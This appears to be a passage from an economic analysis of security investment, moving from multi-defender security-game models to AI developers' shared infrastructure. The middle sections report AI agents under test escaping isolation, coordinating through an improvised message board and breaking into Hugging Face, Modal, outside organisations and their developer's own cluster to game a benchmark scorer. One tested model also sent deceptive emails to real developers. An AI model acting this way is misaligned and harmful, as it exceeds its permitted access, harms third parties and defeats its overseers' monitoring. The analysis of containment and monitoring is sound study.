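Defenders could instead agree on a common plan. *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games* (Gan, Elkind and colleagues, 2020) opens with an example of two defenders whose ships each patrol the same place on half of all days. If they choose their days independently, at least one ship is there on 75 per cent of days and both are there on 25 per cent. If they take turns, one ship is there every day, and neither defender has to patrol more often.

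The defenders in this model hand their guards to a central authority. Each defender reports how good or bad a successful or failed attack on each target would be for it. The authority then decides where to put the guards. If several targets are equally attractive to the attacker, the authority also chooses which one the attacker should prefer, and can steer the attacker there by protecting that target slightly less.

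Gan and colleagues want the authority's rule to meet three requirements. No other plan should help one defender without hurting another, every defender should do at least as well as in the worst equilibrium without coordination, and nobody should gain by lying. They prove that with three or more targets, no rule can meet even the last two together.

The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting. If a voting rule can select any of three or more options and nobody can gain by lying, the rule must always follow the wishes of one particular voter. Here, the voters are the defenders, and the options are the targets that the authority can steer the attacker towards. The defender whose wishes are followed may send him to the target that another defender most wants to keep safe. The second defender could have avoided this by staying out of the scheme and keeping her own guard there.

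If the authority can only recommend where the guards should go, honest reports aren't enough. A defender may be told to guard a target that she would rather see attacked than the others, and she can withdraw her guard to attract the attacker there. Gan and colleagues give an example with three defenders and five targets in which every efficient plan either leaves somebody worse off than they would be without coordination or gives somebody a reason to disobey.

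They also find two rules that partly work. The first maximises the defenders' total payoff while leaving each at least as well off as in one equilibrium without coordination, but it has to assume their reports are true. The second meets all three requirements in a special case. The defenders must already be in a known equilibrium that partly protects every target, and each must always rank the targets in the same order, however well protected they are. The authority then keeps the attack on the same target and protects that target as well as it can. The defenders can't mislead the authority with false reports because it doesn't need any reports from them.

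The authority in these models can't pay anyone. If payments were allowed, it could compensate a defender whose target it leaves exposed. Some payment rules make honesty each party's best choice, although they often leave the authority with a surplus or a deficit.

### Agreements that survive small errors

These plans depend on exact ties between targets, as does the pessimistic rule that Gan and colleagues proposed for uncoordinated defenders. If the defenders have misjudged the attacker's preferences even slightly, there is no tie, and he may attack a target that none of them planned for.

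Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, replace this attacker with one whose behaviour changes smoothly. He usually strikes one of the most attractive targets and rarely strikes one that is clearly worse. They prove that if no defender can gain more than a small amount by changing its plan, slight errors in the estimates of everyone's payoffs and of the attacker's behaviour raise that possible gain by at most an amount proportional to the error. The increase can be larger when the attacker reacts more sharply to differences between targets.

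They also give a fast method for finding such plans, provided there aren't so many guards that an attack is almost certain to fail. The method needs every defender's payoffs as input but gives defenders no incentive to report them honestly.

A second result concerns groups of defenders that pool their guards. Mutzari, Gan and Kraus had already studied such groups in *Coalition Formation in Multi-defender Security Games*. The 2022 paper shows that there is always an agreement under which no group can guarantee every member more than a small gain by leaving. The agreement holds because the remaining defenders can respond to a departure by moving their guards slightly, which sends the attacker to a target that one of the leavers would rather protect.

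This threat works only if the remaining defenders learn of the departure and move their guards before the attack. Carrying it out may also hurt them, since the result doesn't require that they gain from it. Mutzari and colleagues show that there may be no stable agreement under a stricter test, in which the remaining defenders act in their own interests once a group has left. In their example, two pairs of defenders care about different targets. Each pair can secure at least 4 per member by leaving, but no plan gives all four defenders that much.

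The number of guards is fixed in all these models, so they don't show that an agreement would reduce spending. To reduce spending, the defenders would have to agree on how much protection to buy. If the five defenders with v = 3 and c = 1 agreed to buy none, all of them would be better off than in equilibrium. But any of them could then avoid almost all of the loss by secretly buying a slightly better lock. The lock diverts the attacker only if he can see it, however, so the other defenders may be able to see it too.

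### Standards, shared information, insurance and merger

The same five defenders can be used to compare other remedies:

| Arrangement | Spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| no remedy | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| minimum protection level of 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| same minimum, but the attacker sees only who meets it | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| free shared information that halves every attack's chance of success | 5 | 0 | 5 |
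| insurance for half of each loss | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| insurance for the whole loss, at the same premium for everyone | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| one joint defender | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A minimum standard helps when defenders protect themselves too little because they ignore the harm that spreads to others. In Kunreuther and Heal's example, a rule requiring both airlines to screen bags cuts their total cost from 560 to 370. But when an attacker can see how well each defender is protected, a minimum standard doesn't stop defenders from diverting attacks to one another, because they keep competing above the minimum.

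A standard limits diversion if the attacker can see only whether each defender meets it. Exceeding the minimum then doesn't divert the attacker to another defender, so the five defenders stop at 0.5 and save 1 in total. The main objection is that an attacker may be able to find out more than whether a defender meets the standard. Bachrach and colleagues note that he can measure a defender's actual security with ordinary penetration-testing software.

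Pooling information about threats can reduce free-riding if every member has to contribute. The main objection is that it's hard to tell whether a firm has shared everything useful it knows. Pooling also doesn't stop diversion. If shared information halves the chance that any attack succeeds, each of the five defenders still stands to lose 1.5 and can still buy full protection for 1. All five buy it, so the information saves them nothing. In Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's model, countries save money by cooperating against a common threat, because they spend less on defence as the threat shrinks.

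Insurance reduces diversion because insured defenders care less about where the attacker goes. Insuring half the loss isn't enough here, because each defender still has 1.5 at stake. With full insurance and a premium of 0.6 each, nobody buys protection, which is the joint optimum in this example. Insurers normally worry that insured customers will take less care, but here that corrects the over-investment.

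The main objection to insurance is that it doesn't reduce spread or free-riding, and it makes defenders who already spend too little spend even less, as with the car owners who bought too few trackers. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* argues more generally that users often underestimate how much the right security choice depends on the kind of threat they face.

An insurer could offer a discount for better protection, but the effect depends on whom else it insures. If each defender has a different insurer, an insurer saves money when its customer's lock diverts the attacker to another defender, so discounts would still encourage over-investment. An insurer that covers all the defenders gains nothing when the attack moves from one customer to another, so it would offer discounts only for protection that reduces their combined losses.

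A single joint defender removes its members' incentives to divert attacks onto each other and to free-ride, and it takes account of any harm that spreads between them. But a partial merger may achieve nothing. In the example with twelve targets, the total cost was the same under four owners as under twelve. The main objection to a full merger is that members must accept a plan that may leave some of them exposed. When the jeweller moved in next door, the landlord's best choice was to leave the bakery without a lock. A baker who owned her own shop would agree to that only if the jeweller paid her enough, and she would have a reason to exaggerate the value of her stock.

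## Which systems do AI developers share, and who defends them?

Companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, protect some of their computers alone and rely on others that their competitors also use. Who pays for protection, and who suffers when it fails, depends on the kind of system:

| System | Users | Who pays for security | Who loses from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
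| a developer's own cluster of computers | one developer | that developer | the developer, and outsiders if a model escapes or a thief misuses it |
| rented cloud computers | several developers and many other firms | the cloud company for the machines, each customer for what it runs on them | one customer, or many if the cloud company's own defences fail |
| outside evaluators, who test models | several developers | the evaluator for its test environment, the developer for its own checks | the developer, and anyone the model attacks |
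| public hosts, where people share models | developers, companies and researchers | mainly the host | the host and its users |

Break-ins that came to light in the summer of 2026 affected all four kinds of system. The attackers were AI models being tested, and nobody had told them to attack the outside organisations whose systems they entered.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish AI models and data for others to download. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into it. An agent is an AI model that can act on a computer, such as by running programs. In the ExploitGym test, an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in its public products to measure the models' full ability. It had also tried to keep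 the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

Both barriers failed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. From July 13 to 19, they also attacked OpenAI itself and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

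METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Fortune (2026) gave a different explanation at the end of July, reporting that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

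On either account, the agents went to Hugging Face for what they thought it held, rather than because its defences were weaker than another host's. The attack is therefore poor evidence that a stronger defence at Hugging Face would have sent them elsewhere.

METR's account is more independent than OpenAI's, but it has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but provided free access to its models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable.

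### Monitoring that OpenAI had but did not use

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call let it continue. After an outage on July 4, the security team made repairs, but the people leading the response didn't realise how much the agents were communicating. Tests resumed on July 7.

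Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems three days later, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20 and went public the next day.

OpenAI already had a tool that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used the tool on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring after learning what to look for. METR did not check the claim.

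OpenAI had a reason to switch off the safeguards, because they would have hidden what the models could do. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, since staff can watch a test without helping or hindering the agents. Hugging Face suffered part of the harm from the lack of monitoring, much as one airline can be harmed by a bag that another airline failed to screen.

OpenAI bore costs too. It paused some of its training, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on August 26. It moved staff to security and safety work, built more isolated test environments, and now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calls the cost of the response "significant" but gives no figure.

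OpenAI could easily have removed the tasks that nobody could solve before running the test, and doing so might have removed much of the agents' motive to cheat. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. The 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

### Defending a private cluster

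A developer's own cluster holds its most valuable property, the *weights*, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Anthropic describes several threats in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026): thieves may want the weights, the company's own models may break out, and attackers may use AI models to break in.

Anthropic says it began strengthening its defences across the company in early April, before any of the summer's disclosures. It had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its protection, partly because its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It cut the number of accounts with permanent access to weights or customer data, and set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

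Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. Anthropic doesn't say what this cost. If each engineer cost $500,000 a year and was away for three months, the total would be about $19 million, not counting the delayed products, which may have cost more.

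Even a cluster with a single owner contains parts that other companies also use. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a program that distributes software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy of the program, which JFrog makes and sells to other companies too. OpenAI reported one of the flaws to JFrog on July 6. Anyone else running the affected software could benefit from a fix, although OpenAI had paid for the discovery.

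### Competitors in the same cloud

By the end of November 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were both customers of Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon, already Anthropic's main cloud supplier, announced a $38 billion agreement with OpenAI that month. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, OpenAI's longest-standing supplier, in the same month.

Amazon divides security work with its customers, an arrangement it calls "shared responsibility". Amazon protects the buildings, the machines and the software that separates one customer from another, while each customer protects its own accounts, data and programs. A customer's mistake usually exposes only that customer, but a flaw in the software that separates customers could expose many at once.

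The cloud company prevents that second kind of breach and can recover the cost through its prices, so developers don't have to agree on who pays. This avoids the problem of the five firms, which each waited for the others to pay for a shared facility. The cloud company may still spend too little, because a serious breach could cost its customers more than the company would lose in business and compensation, and customers can't easily see how good its defences are.

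An attack can also harm people who have no contract with the cloud company. On July 9, one of OpenAI's agents took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud platform. The agent found nothing useful there, but according to OpenAI it gained a base for later attacks. The owner of such an application has little reason to pay to protect strangers from those attacks.

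### One contractor, four developers

Developers also send their models to outside testers. Anthropic says that the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR, among others, have tested its models, and that other developers also work with the two government bodies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used the same private Israeli contractor, Irregular, for hacking tests.

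Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet, although it was not supposed to be and the models had been told it wasn't. Anthropic disclosed on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that one Claude model uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and that an OpenAI model compromised a website with the same name as its fictional target. A Meta model hacked an outside service. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems.

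In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure and says the firm fixed the problem within a day. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, also treats the cases as one supplier's mistake, although they had looked like four developers separately losing control of their models.

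That explains why the models could reach the internet, but not fully why they attacked what they found there. Anthropic also blames its models' behaviour. Its preliminary finding is that they may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It adds that the test misled them.

A contractor that serves four competitors can expose all four with one mistake, and it learns things that each of them needs to know. Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July. When Martin asked in early August whether other clients had had the same problem, it declined to say. The four developers' cases became public over seven weeks, with Google's last. Constantin places the incidents in May, but PBS reports that Anthropic's earliest were in April.

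After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, Anthropic reviewed its own test records and found its three incidents without having to wait for the contractor. It urged other developers to review their records too. OpenAI's disclosure therefore helped a competitor find a problem that had a different cause.

It isn't clear who will pay for the harm to the organisations that the models entered. Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't answer Martin's questions about possible legal action. Unless the victims can recover their losses, the contractor and the developers have no financial reason to count those losses in full when deciding how carefully to isolate a test.

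Anthropic admits that it relied mostly on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It usually reviewed only a sample of the records, and only after the tests had finished. Its effort to strengthen its own clusters had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". So at least one company's private system was better protected than the shared contractor. This could be the free-riding that the models of shared systems predict, or the company may not have foreseen the problem.

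### New rules for testers

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them with practices that it has asked every organisation running such tests with reduced safeguards to adopt. Test environments should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should first let the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution. Testers should tell the model what it must not touch, because it may have internet access even if it has been told otherwise. A monitor should end any run that goes outside the agreed limits.

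If a contractor uses the same test environment for all its clients, the others could free-ride on the standard Anthropic negotiates. Anthropic still has a strong reason to negotiate it, since the next incident could involve its own model.

A sealed environment isn't suitable for every test. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model internet access for one evaluation. The model invented online identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to real developers. Lahav and the institute argue that controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet, may be the best way to measure some models' hacking ability. Evaluators may therefore have to choose between a more accurate test and a safer one, and outsiders who never agreed to the test bear part of the risk.

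The evaluators depend on the developers as well. METR investigated OpenAI's incident, and Anthropic plans to have it review the incidents involving Claude. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that it needs good relationships with these companies and that fear of discouraging them from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

### A public host with a new owner in prospect

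NVIDIA says more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, which holds over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. Estrada (2026) puts Hugging Face's revenue at roughly $150 million a year. If a breach cost each of those companies only $1,000, their combined loss would be $200 million, more than Hugging Face's annual revenue.

Low revenue limits what Hugging Face can spend, but its owners have much more than a year's revenue to lose. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its annual revenue. Hugging Face is worth that much only while people trust it enough to keep using it, so a breach that drove them away could be very expensive for its owner.

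Users can also weaken the host's defences. OpenAI's agents first used login credentials that some Hugging Face users had left in public, then exploited flaws in the site itself. The host can look for exposed credentials and cancel them, but it can't take every precaution for its users.

Nvidia has promised to strengthen Hugging Face's infrastructure. It has far more money than Hugging Face and another reason to protect the site, because many developers who use it also use Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face hadn't gone through by mid-November. According to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, officials at the US Department of Justice have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had championed open models, resigned in November.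 Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* still gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date.

### Human thieves and security levels

In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers for the benefit of China. An employee has access only to his own employer's secrets, so stricter controls on staff at Google wouldn't have sent Ding to steal from OpenAI. But a foreign government that recruits employees could approach someone at another company instead.

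The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told the staff but not the public, so competitors had no public warning that might have led them to look for the same intruder.

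*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, proposed five security levels for comparing defences against thieves. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand the most capable states. Lahav, who now runs Irregular, co-wrote the report. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted its own security standard, ASL-3, which covers criminals, corporate spies and most other attackers, but excludes states that specifically target the company with their most advanced methods. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic gives its wider security aim as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models.

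Competitors and attackers can learn from a published level roughly how strong a defence is meant to be, but not how strong it is in practice. RAND's levels also measure only how hard it is to steal a model. Claude entered organisations from Irregular's test environment without being stolen, so those organisations needed a different kind of protection.

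## Would competing AI developers spend too much on defence?

The models suggest that competing AI developers could spend too much on protecting their own clusters and too little on the systems they share. Nobody seems to have published a model that tests this directly, in which several developers choose their security spending and an attacker chooses which one to target. Majumdar and Chavan include an attacker but only one defender. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a single AI lab decides how to release a model that can help both hackers and the people they attack, but the hackers don't attack the lab. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that incentives in AI safety can resemble those in information security, but it studies the supply chain between a model provider and the firms that build on its model.

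### Predictions for four kinds of system

The predictions below are inferences from the models and the incidents of 2026, not measurements. The benchmark is the defence spending the developers would choose together, so it leaves out harm to the public.

| System | Diversion | Spread | Shared loss | Attacker capacity | Visible protection | Predicted error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
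| a developer's own cluster | possible, if thieves would accept any leading model | some, if a stolen model helps a new competitor | little | few clusters at a time for human thieves | in outline | too much | low |
| rented cloud computers | weak | strong if the barriers between customers fail | large | many customers through one flaw | hardly | too little | low |
| outside evaluators | weak | strong if several developers use one contractor | large | whatever the tested model can reach | hardly | too little | medium |
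| public hosts | weak, if the attacker wants something only that host holds | strong | large | many users at once | partly | too little | low |

Developers will over-invest in defending their own clusters only if thieves compare developers, would take a model from any of them and can't rob them all. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025, so there is no public record of thieves moving from one developer to another. The report also finds that security varies across the industry and that some developers have made no public commitments about it. If developers were racing to outdo one another, their defences would probably be more alike, although differences in how much they have to lose could also explain the variation.

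A government that wants one company's model may not switch to another target. Bono argues that when the prize is large enough, better detection makes an attacker change tactics rather than targets. A defender who connects signals from many systems can spot complicated attacks more easily, so the attacker tries simpler ones on the same company. In that case, the company's spending doesn't harm its competitors.

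The prediction is firmest for evaluators, because a contractor's mistake can harm several developers and many outsiders, and no one who pays for the contractor's security bears the whole loss. The same is partly true of cloud providers and public hosts, although they have stronger commercial reasons to pay for security.

### What is a rival's trouble worth?

A developer may want an attacker to choose a competitor, both to avoid the attack and because the competitor's trouble may help the developer get ahead. Lou and colleagues' general model can include this second benefit, because an owner's losses depend on whether the attacker leaves the owner's target alone, attacks it and fails, or attacks it and succeeds.

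Suppose five developers each have one cluster, which costs 2 to protect fully. A developer loses 1 more from a successful attack than from a failed one. Let x be how much better off a developer is when the attacker targets another developer than when the developer has to repel the attack itself.

If all five have full protection, each faces a one in five chance of having to repel the attack, so each one's expected cost is 2 + x/5. A developer that drops its protection is certain to suffer a successful attack, which costs it 1 + x. It therefore keeps its protection if

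2 + x/5 ≤ 1 + x,

which means that x must be at least 1.25. Below that, Lou and colleagues' approximate equilibrium gives the predictions in the first three rows:

| x | Protection level | Total cost, separate developers | Total cost, single owner | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.50 | 1.00 | 4.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 8.25 | 1.50 | 6.75 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 9.00 |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 11.25 | 2.25 | 9.00 |

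A single owner of all five clusters would buy no protection in any row, because full protection costs 10 and prevents a loss of only 1. The size of x doesn't affect her choice, since the attack always falls on one of her clusters. Separate developers compete to shift the attack onto somebody else, and in this example their rivalry can double the waste.

When everyone has full protection, however, every attack fails. A large x must therefore come from the trouble that even a failed attack causes, such as the cost of investigating it or the delay to a rival that has to do so. Suppose instead that a developer gains g only when an attack on a rival succeeds. A developer with slightly more protection than the others then pays 2q and gains g with probability 1 − q, while one that gives up protection loses 1. The two choices cost the same when

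q = (1 + g)/(2 + g).

With g = 1.25, the predicted protection level is 0.69, and no value of g raises it to 1. If a rival's breach harms the developer half as much as its own breach would, g is −0.5 and the level falls to 0.33.

A model of competing AI labs gives a rough idea of how much a lab gains when a rival is delayed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026), not the Gan who studied coordinated guards, supposes that three labs compete for a commercial prize and that arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning it. In the main version, the formulas imply that delaying one lab by a month raises each of the others' chances from 33 to 34 per cent, and that delaying it by a year raises them to 42 per cent. Gan chose the parameter behind these figures to fit an assumed speed of development, so they aren't estimates from real competition.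 But they suggest that a lab gains little from a rival's short investigation and could gain a lot from the destruction of the rival's cluster.

Theft differs from sabotage because the victim still has its model afterwards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief who copies a model's weights could erase years of technological advantage and make the race between developers worse. The thief, or whoever receives the weights, may then compete with every developer. A developer could therefore gain from sabotage of a rival but lose from theft from one, giving g opposite signs in the two cases.

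The direct loss from a theft may also shrink. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a hypothetical future in which the cost of training a model stops rising while the computing needed to run it grows a hundredfold. A thief would avoid the training cost but still pay the much larger running cost. If this halved the direct stake in the example to 0.5, the five developers would stay at full protection only if x were at least 1.88.

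### Security that slows development

Competition can also make developers spend too little on security, because precautions such as isolating a cluster, limiting researchers' access and checking what AI agents do can delay the next model.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how a race can weaken safety precautions. In the model, each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams.

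Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and all choose the same s. If one team lowers s by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by δ. The benefit and the cost are equal when se/μ = 1/n, so

s = μ/(en),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a precaution level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster therefore rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If the five teams had half as much enmity, they would choose 0.4.

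This model only partly fits security. In the model, only the winner's precautions matter, but a thief can also steal from a lab that is behind. Some security measures, such as guards, also cost money without slowing research, so developers in a race might spend freely on them while neglecting controls that take up researchers' time.

Much of the harm a developer suffers from losing time comes from falling behind its competitors, which doesn't happen if all developers slow down by the same amount. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, report that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both favoured a pause if every competitor paused too.

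To see how this interacts with diversion, suppose that a breach costs its victim 6 and that full protection costs each of five developers 1. Full protection also takes time, which costs a developer t if its rivals lose none. If they all lose the same time, assume that it costs them nothing. A single owner would then always buy full protection, because that costs 5 and prevents a loss of 6. Separate developers choose these levels:

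| Cost of falling behind (t) | Attacker picks the weakest | Attacker picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0 |

An attacker who looks for the weakest developer gives each of them a strong reason to accept the delay, because one that neglects security is certain to lose 6. If the attacker picks at random, full protection saves a developer only 1.2 on average, and even a small cost of falling behind makes it stop paying. The race is therefore most likely to weaken security against attackers who don't compare developers. (The assumption that a shared delay is free makes the joint optimum look cheaper than it would be, since customers would also have to wait.)

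*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though building the technology has a negative expected value for them. Security could also lose resources to speed if it needs the same engineers and computers as research. But *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a firm may instead wait to learn from its rivals' experience, which would leave it more time for security.

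*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence. Participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made unsafe choices more likely, though this finding comes from exploratory analyses. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment doesn't show how people would act if others bore the harm.

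### Too much for the developers, too little for the public

A thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards, and wouldn't face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain its developer. The public would bear much of the resulting harm, so a developer has little reason to count it when deciding how much to spend on defence.

As in the earlier examples of harm to outsiders, spending can then be too high for the defenders and too low for society. If a breach at one of the five developers would also do 20 of harm to the public, and x is 0, the expected costs are:

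| Protection level | Developers' total cost | Harm to the public | Society's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (developers' joint optimum) | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| 0.5 (separate developers) | 5.5 | 10 | 15.5 |
| 1 (best for society) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the developers agreed to stop competing on defence, they would save 4.5 in total, but the public would lose another 10. Evidence that developers spend more on defence than is best for them collectively would therefore not be enough to justify a tax on their security spending or an agreement to reduce it.

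### Attackers that want a test score

The agents that broke into Hugging Face chose it for what they thought it held, so the argument about diversion may not apply to attackers like them.

The attacker in Bono's model chooses the target with the highest value multiplied by the chance of success. Suppose an agent values one system at 10 and several others at 1 each, and the others have no protection. It attacks the valuable system until that system's protection level passes 0.9. Below that level, better protection makes the attack more likely to fail but doesn't make the agent switch targets. If the agent needs one particular file, the other systems are worth nothing to it, so no level of protection on the system holding the file will make it attack another one instead.

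If a company blocks direct access, an agent may still look for a way in through a weaker third party, such as the owner of the application on Modal that one of OpenAI's agents took over. This would be a form of diversion, but the victim might be a small firm that has never competed with an AI developer and doesn't know it needs to protect itself.

When an attack starts in a developer's own test, the most useful precaution is to keep the agent inside the test. Containment protects everyone the agent might have attacked, without diverting the attack to someone else. The developer has some reason to pay for it, since the agent could attack the developer too, as OpenAI's agents did. But much of the benefit goes to outsiders, so the models predict that developers will spend too little on containment, even if they spend too much on keeping thieves out.

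These agents may also be hard to deter. A burglar gives up when the effort or the risk of arrest is too great, but an agent in a test may keep trying until it runs out of time or computing power. But unlike the baker, who can't change what the burglar wants, a developer chooses how to train its agents and which tasks to give them. Removing impossible tasks, or training agents to stop when they leave the permitted systems, may protect third parties more cheaply than stronger defences.

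This doesn't apply to every AI agent. If a criminal tells an agent to steal any leading model, the agent may compare developers more thoroughly than a human thief could, so small differences in protection would matter more. With enough copies of the agent, though, the criminal could attack all the developers at once and wouldn't have to choose.

### Audits, evaluators and common standards

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, use an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards.

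The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Its controls concern what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, so it is more likely to improve containment than protection against theft. Developers probably spend too little on containment, but an auditor will help only if it checks contractors' test environments as well as the developer's own.

The companies don't have to publish the audit results. Detailed results would help attackers find the weakest developer, and could start the kind of competition that visible locks cause. But if the results stay secret, each developer may suspect that its rivals are saving time by neglecting security. Publishing only whether each developer meets a common standard would be a compromise, provided attackers can't work out the details for themselves.

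Even audits that make development safer may help less than they seem to, because developers can respond by going faster. In Gan's main scenario, three labs each put 5 per cent of their computing power into safety and 50 per cent into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If every lab has to put 25 per cent into safety, they raise the research share to 75 per cent, and the risk falls to 54 per cent. It would fall to 4 per cent if the labs also chose their research share jointly. Gan took the starting risk from another group's worked example, and the model leaves out theft, so these numbers don't measure how much security an audit would add.

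A careful developer acting alone also reduces the risk less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to 10 per cent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 46 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 68 per cent. If all three cut their share to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 52 per cent.

A common security standard could remove the penalty for being careful. In the earlier example with t = 1 and an attacker who picks at random, none of the five developers buys protection, and they lose 6. If a standard makes all of them buy it, they spend 5 and nobody falls behind. But developers would have to trust each other to comply, because one that secretly ignored the standard would gain time on its rivals.

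Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and can see its unreleased models, might provide that assurance. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms find it harder to keep to a safe pace when each can hide its progress for a while, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before the other responds. Evaluators could shorten the time that progress stays hidden, but only if they are allowed to tell rivals or a regulator what they find, since reporting only to the company would give its rivals no more reason to trust it.

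More information can increase the danger. When Armstrong and colleagues let two teams with μ and e equal to 1 learn their capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that competitors compete less when they learn that they are far apart, and harder when they learn that they are close.

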